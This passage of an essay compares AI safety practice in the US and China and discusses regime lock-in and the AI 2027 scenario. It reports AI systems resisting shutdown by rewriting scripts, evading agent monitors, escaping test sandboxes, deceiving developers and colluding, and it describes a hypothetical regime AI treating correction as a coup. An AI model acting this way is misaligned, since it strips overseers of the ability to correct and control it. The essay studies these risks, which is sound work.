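| Google DeepMind | UK, American-owned | 2.01 | D | Yes | No |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | F | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | No | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No | No |

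The five American-owned companies scored 1.78 on average, and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies, and Mistral came last, so being based in a democracy doesn't guarantee a good score. No company did well on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

The index partly measures how much companies disclose. The experts relied mainly on public information and a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer. A Chinese company that tests its models thoroughly but privately would get little credit. To reduce this bias, the institute gave the experts a summary of China's rules. The experts judged that the Chinese companies' scores mostly reflected those rules rather than the companies' own efforts.

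Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments. None of the Chinese companies that had signed an international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it, though compliance was also patchy elsewhere.

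DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026, too late for the index. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model that is less capable than the best open-weight models once it passes a safety assessment. A model that matches or beats them needs approval from a new ethics committee of at least seven people, mostly DeepSeek staff. For a model that matches the world's frontier models, the company must also have written evidence that the remaining risk is well below its red lines. It assigns a tier separately for each of four kinds of risk, including loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek also tests models without the safeguards that protect its own service, because people who download the weights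 won't have those safeguards.

The tiers depend on what other companies' models can do, so the standard can loosen as those models improve. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking skill. A new DeepSeek model that scores 60 would need the committee's approval. If the best open-weight model later reaches 70, a DeepSeek model that scores 65 would fall into the lowest tier, although it is more capable than the one that needed approval.

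A Chinese lead would have the opposite effect. DeepSeek's best models might then be at the frontier, and they would all fall into the strictest tier. But the approvals apply to releasing models, so, like the Interim Measures, they don't cover systems that stay inside the laboratory.

### Testing and outside scrutiny

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for only 31, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had results by the time they launched, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested others without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly did when it tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills. The 857 models must include many minor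 ones, and there is no comparable count for American companies.

DeepSeek has since become more open. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), agreed the fee in advance, and had no power to review or veto the findings. In the tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of relevant cases without added safeguards, and in 12 per cent with them. Concordia AI urges caution about these figures because the model often recognised that it was in a test. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to get past its defences.

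Concordia AI could only send the model questions and tasks through DeepSeek's programming interface. Outsiders have had much deeper access at OpenAI. A researcher from the evaluation group METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and that when the testing began OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, but they became public and the company fixed at least part of the problem. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

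American companies' arrangements also have gaps. According to the index, almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only after a period of broad use inside the company, by which time the model might already have had a chance to escape.

Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Regulators don't make up for this by requiring tests for loss of control, since their tests are mostly about content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

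Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But the research groups are concentrated at universities, so the papers are weak evidence of what companies do.

### Incidents and silence

According to Thorbecke, the American company Frontier Security disclosed that Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of its test environment during cybersecurity testing. Outsiders can test Kimi K3 because its weights are public. They could not have found the same behaviour in a model that a Chinese laboratory kept private.

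Chinese developers do discuss the problem in general terms, which is easier than publishing an account of their own models misbehaving. Thorbecke mentions a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

Governments in both countries want companies to report incidents. China issued emergency guidelines for generative AI in September 2025, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. New York's law requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports go to officials, so the public might not see them in either country. But American companies and their critics have made several failures public, including an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July.

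How much a company's silence reveals depends on how likely it would be to speak. Suppose there is an even chance that a laboratory has a serious incident in a given year. If an open laboratory discloses such incidents 80 per cent of the time, a year of silence should lower our estimate that it had one to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

If a secretive laboratory discloses them only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate hardly moves:

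0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

As with reactor accidents, a count of known incidents would flatter the secretive laboratory.

### Pauses and delays

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

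OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

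Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

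These delays were short, but the companies chose them in the middle of a race. However, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the decision depend on what competitors did.

The nearest Chinese equivalent is Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3. The company said the model had become so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that it needed safety testing first, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay before release is an open-weight developer's last chance to stop, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

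### Staff who speak out

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson had quit OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

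There is no known Chinese equivalent. The index's experts noted that nobody had reported whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, but neither company has published a way for staff to raise concerns. Among American companies, the experts marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

Resignations are a crude warning, because people may leave for many reasons and often can't reveal the evidence that worried them. But resigning can make an American researcher's worries public when managers aren't listening, whereas a Chinese researcher's worries would probably stay private.

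### What governments required

Most of these safety measures were the companies' own decisions:

| Measure | Who decided | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses | Company | Safety |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Company | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic's training delay | Company | Security and alignment |
| Delay of GLM-5.3's weights | Company, apparently | Hacking skills |
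| DeepSeek's release policy | Company, perhaps partly to comply with rules | Four risks, including loss of control |
| Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 | US government | National security |
| Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | US government | Consumer protection |
| Tests and filings for Chinese chatbots | Chinese government | Mainly political content |

It is harder to tell what Chinese companies chose freely. DeepSeek set up its ethics committee some months after an April 2026 regulation required AI companies to have one. Officials may also have privately encouraged Z.ai to wait.

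The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation could reveal failures that the companies had kept quiet, but it might also lead them to put less in writing.

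The US government has also shown that it can stop a model quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The order blocked foreigners' access, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). The order weakens the claim that a democracy couldn't act, but it isn't evidence that the US government would act to prevent a loss of control.

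RANE reports that Chinese officials were meanwhile discussing export limits of their own and considering whether to make leaking a company's model technology a national security offence. Both governments were more willing to restrict foreigners' access to models than to slow the models' development.

Beijing responded more gently when an AI agent called OpenClaw became a craze in China, issuing guidance rather than banning it. The national cyber emergency centre advised users and companies, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software safely, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Beijing also has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, as The Straits Times notes.

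### China's record of stopping things

Beijing's campaign against technology companies from 2020 to 2022 is the best-known example of centralised restraint. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they halted the share sale of Ant Group, his financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share sale in history. In July 2021 regulators ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, four days after the company listed its shares in New York. Later that month the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects.

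Some of these actions were about safety in a broad sense. Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while banks carried most of the risk, and officials worried about what Didi's data might reveal to foreigners. But the government also wanted to curb monopolies, reduce the cost of raising children and assert its authority over powerful businessmen. It was willing to let its most successful companies lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value, which is consistent with the regime-fear argument. It eased the pressure in 2022, when the economy was struggling.

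The campaign was fast once it began, but regulators had let many of these companies grow for years with little interference. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* cites a 2025 report that similarly describes Chinese AI regulation as "campaign-style enforcement" that is "selective and uneven". A government that works this way may not act until there is a shock, and with AI that shock could be the loss of control itself.

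The case of He Jiankui was more clearly about safety. In November 2018 He, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. The authorities ordered an investigation within about a day and suspended his research within the week. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime. Officials were probably also embarrassed, because scientists around the world had condemned the experiment.

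By then, the twins had already been born. Chinese guidelines had prohibited such experiments since 2003, but He Jiankui had used forged ethics papers, and the authorities apparently learned of the births only when the news broke. Several American scientists had known what he was doing and had not alerted the authorities. The Chinese state responded very effectively once it knew, but it failed to detect the experiment in time, and that weakness would matter most with a misaligned AI system.

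Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips is the only one of these cases in which it directly held back its own AI developers. Donald Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow the sales, and by mid-January Chinese customs officials were reportedly turning the chips away. The main motive was almost certainly to help China's own chip industry, and the decision may have made AI less safe. People Asia Society spoke to argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories less of it for testing and evaluation, and a Chinese limit would do the same.

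In all three cases, Beijing acted within days or weeks of deciding that something was a problem, and in two it accepted large costs. But none of the cases involved stopping a profitable technology because of a danger that had not yet caused visible harm.

### Comparing companies at different stages

Chinese developers have faced fewer hard choices because their models are less capable. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested. DeepSeek therefore had less reason to pause than OpenAI did. The same gap led Huawei's Eric Xu to suggest that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

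Comparing companies when their models are equally capable would be fairer. If Chinese models are eight months behind, as CAISI estimated for an earlier version of V4 Pro, then in about April 2027 they would reach the level at which OpenAI first paused. By then, Chinese companies would have had eight months to learn from American failures, an advantage they would lose if they took the lead.

The first serious test of DeepSeek's policy would come when one of its models reached the top tier. The company would have to withhold the weights if it could not show that the model was safe enough, even though it has built its reputation on giving them away. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that AI companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The Chinese government could insist that DeepSeek keep its promise, or press it to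 release the model anyway.

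## Scenarios in which a regime's values become permanent

Value lock-in would permanently take away the freedom of leaders, and of whoever replaces them, to change their minds. That freedom makes it possible to reverse decisions such as China's zero-COVID policy, which the government dropped within days, or an AI company's pause in training.

Lock-in is a separate danger from loss of control, because a regime could become permanent while its rulers kept perfect control of their AI. But lock-in makes some losses of control harder to prevent, and it affects whether a lower risk of losing control is worth having.

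### How AI could preserve a regime

For years, the idea of lock-in had little detailed argument behind it. *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* acknowledges that the treatment of lock-in in a series of essays on AI's long-term importance was "pretty hand-wavy" and rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later developed the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursued the same goals for millions of years.

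The first step is to preserve the regime's goals exactly. A founder's wishes are normally lost when he dies, and later generations reinterpret whatever he wrote down. An AI system is a digital file, so its owners can store many copies, compare them and repair any that have changed. Unlike a written constitution, a stored AI can also answer questions about cases its makers never imagined.

The regime would then have AI enforce its goals by doing the work of officials, police and soldiers. If one of these systems began to drift from those goals, the others could check it against the stored original and replace it.

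AI could then remove most of the causes by which regimes have ended:

| How regimes have ended | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| The leader dies and his successors disagree with him | China after Mao | AI keeps applying the dead leader's goals |
| The elite loses faith | The Soviet Union under Gorbachev | The regime no longer depends on officials' beliefs |
| People revolt | East Germany, 1989 | AI detects and stops organisers early |
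| Soldiers change sides | Romania, 1989 | AI-controlled weapons replace soldiers |
| Foreigners conquer the country | Nazi Germany | Nothing, unless the regime is stronger than all its rivals |

To last indefinitely, a regime would have to remove nearly all the risks that could end it. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and only a 1 per cent chance of lasting 459 years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about one in 95,000.

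The argument also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they want, which nobody can do yet. If a ruler wrongly believed that his engineers had succeeded, he might make an AI's misaligned goals permanent instead of his own.

### Succession as a limit on autocracy

The economist Bryan Caplan described this danger before anyone had worked out how AI might cause it. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) is about totalitarian states, which try to remake human behaviour through terror and an all-embracing ideology. He asks whether such states were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky that they didn't last.

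Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that past totalitarian regimes did not last. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, secure in power even while millions of people starved. Their systems softened because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power".

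Caplan blames much of this loss of zeal on contact with freer countries. Party elites travelled and saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could protect its future leaders from this contact by closing its borders, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would escape it because there would be no rivals to fall behind and no foreign countries for its elites to envy.

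AI might also let a country close itself off without stagnating, if it could do the country's research. If AI kept applying the founder's goals, it would matter much less whether his successors believed in them. Writing on Econlib in 2005, Caplan described the great technological danger as anything that helps solve the problem of succession.

There is very little history to test this account. Caplan himself says the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one observation. North Korea seems to be an exception, since it has kept its system through two successions. A commenter quoted in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that a ruling family can choose heirs who are as brutal as the founder, though another commenter doubts that heredity makes this easier.

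The account also applies less well to China today. Caplan considers China to have been authoritarian rather than totalitarian since Deng's reforms, and he notes that authoritarian states have been much more durable. Their people are often prosperous enough that seeing other countries does little damage to morale. Succession might therefore change China's policies without ending party rule, as it did after Mao. It would still be a chance to correct mistakes, and because Xi holds so much power, his eventual departure may be China's best opportunity to do so.

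Caplan guessed that a lasting totalitarian world government has a 5 per cent chance of arising within the next thousand years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a much lower estimate, which is also a guess.

### A flaw found late

An AI that protects a regime's goals has to stop people from changing them, including people who only want to correct a mistake. Suppose a ruler tells his AI to prevent disorder and to treat any attempt to alter its instructions as a coup. Fifteen years later, engineers discover that it counts disagreement among ministers as disorder and has been arranging the removal of anyone who argues. When the ruler's successor orders the engineers to fix this, the AI treats the order as a coup.

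At that point people have lost control, even though the AI has passed every test for fifteen years. A regime that could still be corrected might have fixed the flaw quickly.

The ruler could avoid this by keeping the power to change the AI's goals and passing it to his successor. But then the successor could abandon the ruler's values, so the lock-in would be much weaker. A ruler mainly concerned with his own power would probably keep the ability to change the AI's goals for as long as he lived. He would be most tempted to give it up near the end of his life, when he had little to lose and the most reason to distrust his heirs.

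Somebody would also have to report the flaw, and the dictator's information problem makes that less likely. Caplan thinks totalitarianism makes other catastrophes more likely partly for this reason, although he also thinks such states can deal well with disasters they take seriously. After Chernobyl, Swedish experts revealed what Soviet officials were hiding, but a worldwide regime would have no foreign observers to do the same.

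A democracy could make the same mistake with better intentions. If Americans had been able to make their 1789 constitution permanent, it would have continued to protect slavery. An AI that enforced today's constitution forever would preserve whatever faults later generations might find in it.

### When a safer ruler is not a better one

Some people would prefer the lead to go to whichever state was less likely to lose control of its AI. That is reasonable if any future under human control would be about equally good. If not, it also matters how good a future each state would bring about.

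Let *p* be the probability of losing control and *v* the value of the future if people keep control. Count a future after loss of control as worth 0. The expected value of a state's lead is then

(1 − *p*) × *v*

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a democracy has *p* = 0.2 and *v* = 1, so its lead is worth 0.8. If a future controlled by an autocracy would also be worth 0.8, the autocracy's lead could at best match the democracy's, and only if *p* = 0.

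If the democracy's *p* is 0.5, its lead is worth only 0.5. The autocracy now matches it with *p* = 0.375, because (1 − 0.375) × 0.8 = 0.5. The higher the risk when the democracy leads, the more a given reduction in risk can make up for a worse government.

| Value of the autocracy's future | Highest *p* that matches a democracy with *p* = 0.2 | Highest *p* that matches a democracy with *p* = 0.5 |
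|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | Cannot match | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | Cannot match | Cannot match |

This helps explain why people who agree about the risk of losing control can still disagree about who should lead. Those who think disaster is likely either way will care mostly about *p*, while those who expect the technical problems to be solved will care mostly about *v*.

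If a permanent ruler were cruel enough, the future under him could be worse than one after loss of control, and *v* would be negative. With *v* = −0.5, making his AI safer by reducing *p* from 0.4 to 0.1 would lower the expected value from −0.3 to −0.45.

### How good would the controlled future be?

OscarD, who expects a Chinese lead to make loss of control more likely, also thinks the future would be worse if China kept control. He doesn't expect most people to be miserable, and he thinks average welfare might be fairly high because an advanced AI could prevent economic blunders like the Great Leap Forward. But he thinks the best possible futures probably depend on moral ideas nobody has thought of yet. He believes that most recent moral progress, such as greater concern for women, minorities and animals, began in the West, and that a society with many competing views is more likely to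 keep making progress. He cites Taiwan, which shares much of China's heritage but is far more liberal, as a sign that the problem is the Communist Party's system of government rather than Chinese values.

If the difference between a decent future and the best one is as large as OscarD suggests, *v* for an autocracy might be 0.1 or less. No reduction in risk could then make up for the lower value unless the democracy's own *p* was above 0.9. But someone who mainly wants people to survive and live comfortably might put *v* at 0.9. Most of the disagreement is about what makes a future good, which evidence about today's governments won't settle.

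A secure regime might also become kinder. OscarD suggests that rulers who knew nobody could overthrow them would have less reason to punish dissent. If tiny drones could stop anyone who turned violent, the state could let people say what they liked. He isn't confident, because authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed even when they were firmly in power. In Caplan's account, Stalin and Mao were secure but did some of their worst killing anyway. Their successors relaxed the repression, and lock-in could prevent that kind of change.

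The rulers' goals therefore matter as well as how they took power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800 largely to fanatical ideologies. One commenter on the post argued that rulers who only want power would at least be open to compromise and to rethinking their goals, whereas fanatics might want to inflict suffering for its own sake. If so, a party leadership that doesn't believe its own ideology would be less dangerous than one that does.

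Some people think China would share the benefits of AI more fairly. A contributor to the 2025 LessWrong thread argued that American wealth has gone mostly to the very rich and that the Communist Party keeps its capitalists under control. Another replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has preferred investing in industry to giving consumers money.

Wei Dai, a commenter on OscarD's post, was torn and slightly inclined to prefer a Chinese lead. He said that the West has more people than China who believe some behaviour deserves eternal punishment. David Althaus, who had surveyed people in several countries, replied that about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such punishment, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. His team had excluded nearly two-thirds of the sample, mostly for careless or inconsistent answers, so the difference may not be real.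 The difference would also matter little if a handful of leaders chose the values.

The answer also depends on how much of the world the regime would govern. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* argues that a Chinese lead might protect the party from being overthrown without leading China to overthrow Western governments. Suppose life under the regime is worth 0.4 and life elsewhere is worth 1. If the regime controls everything, *v* is 0.4. If it governs a fifth of the future, *v* is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.88. The higher value depends on other countries staying strong enough to remain independent and on China's leaders staying uninterested in ruling them.

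### Leaders who were once elected

An American lead would not necessarily preserve democracy. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* called it naive to expect an American president with decisive power over AI to give it up, since presidents have also sought power. The essay says AI would probably help lock in an American oligarchy, though perhaps a less bad one than China's.

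The United States has courts, a free press and elections, which are usually cited as safeguards against this outcome. In the 2025 thread, one contributor expected Americans to get a couple of chances to change direction radically before anyone could lock in the long-term future, while China might get none. This is an advantage if AI develops over a decade, but if the decisive period fits within one presidential term, voters will have no presidential election in which to change direction. The institutions that might resist a president also depend on people who can refuse orders, and AI could replace many of those people.

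Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the democracy's leaders entrench themselves, and that the future would then be worth 0.6. The democracy's *v* falls from 1 to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. This is still better than an autocracy with *v* = 0.8 at equal risk. But if the democracy's *p* is 0.2, its lead is worth about 0.70, and the autocracy can match it with *p* = 0.12. Without the chance of entrenchment, the autocracy would have needed *p* = 0.

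### What *AI 2027* assumes

The best-known scenario about these questions is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as they race to build superintelligence.

In the story, China's leader is suspicious of software companies at first but commits to AI in mid-2026. He begins to nationalise AI research, and the best researchers gradually join one project led by DeepCent, at a huge data centre beside a nuclear power plant. DeepCent remains about six months behind, so Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model in February 2027. The American president considers nationalising OpenBrain but decides against it after technology industry advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

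OpenBrain's researchers later find that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its misalignment. The news leaks, the public is furious, and a small group of company leaders and officials must decide whether to slow down. The evidence is ambiguous, China is only months behind, and the people deciding would lose power by stopping.

The story then has two endings. In one, the race continues, the American and Chinese AIs agree on a compromise that serves neither country's people, and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, development slows, and OpenBrain shuts down the suspect model and builds safer ones. China's AI turns out to be misaligned and secretly makes a deal with the American one, and the party loses power as a result.

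The LessWrong essay argues that the American half of the story is realistic in showing a government that is reluctant to interfere and acts only after a public outcry. It also argues that the story's hopeful American outcome, in which officials closely oversee AI development, is close to what China already has. This overstates China's oversight, because Chinese officials have mostly supervised what models say rather than whether they deceive their developers.

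Some of the scenario's assumptions can already be checked. The real gap between the countries in 2026 was close to the story's six months, but the Chinese government did not merge the country's developers that year. The American government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, acting earlier than in the story, though for reasons of national security. OpenAI paused some of its training without waiting for a public outcry.

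A scenario can show that a chain of events is consistent, and it can expose an assumption that a general argument hides. *AI 2027* shows, for example, how much could depend on a few people who would lose power by slowing down. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. But players in an exercise act on their own beliefs about how Xi or an American president would behave, so their choices aren't independent evidence about either leader.

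A scenario also cannot show how likely its ending is. A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given those before it, has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. The authors say they were trying to predict events but also call the task impossible. They wrote the disastrous ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful path. The year 2027 was their single most likely date for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

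China never leads in either ending, which is the largest gap for the question of a Chinese lead. In the story, the Chinese government takes risks to catch up, and readers must guess whether it would take the same risks if it were ahead.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author, has since argued for avoiding the race altogether. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan he helped write, in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. It lists concentrated power among the dangers that more time would reduce. Such an agreement would allow time for more elections in democracies, and possibly new leaders in autocracies, before anyone could make their values permanent. Caplan's warning about world government is a reason to design the agreement carefully, so that the body that checks compliance doesn't become a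 government nobody can remove.
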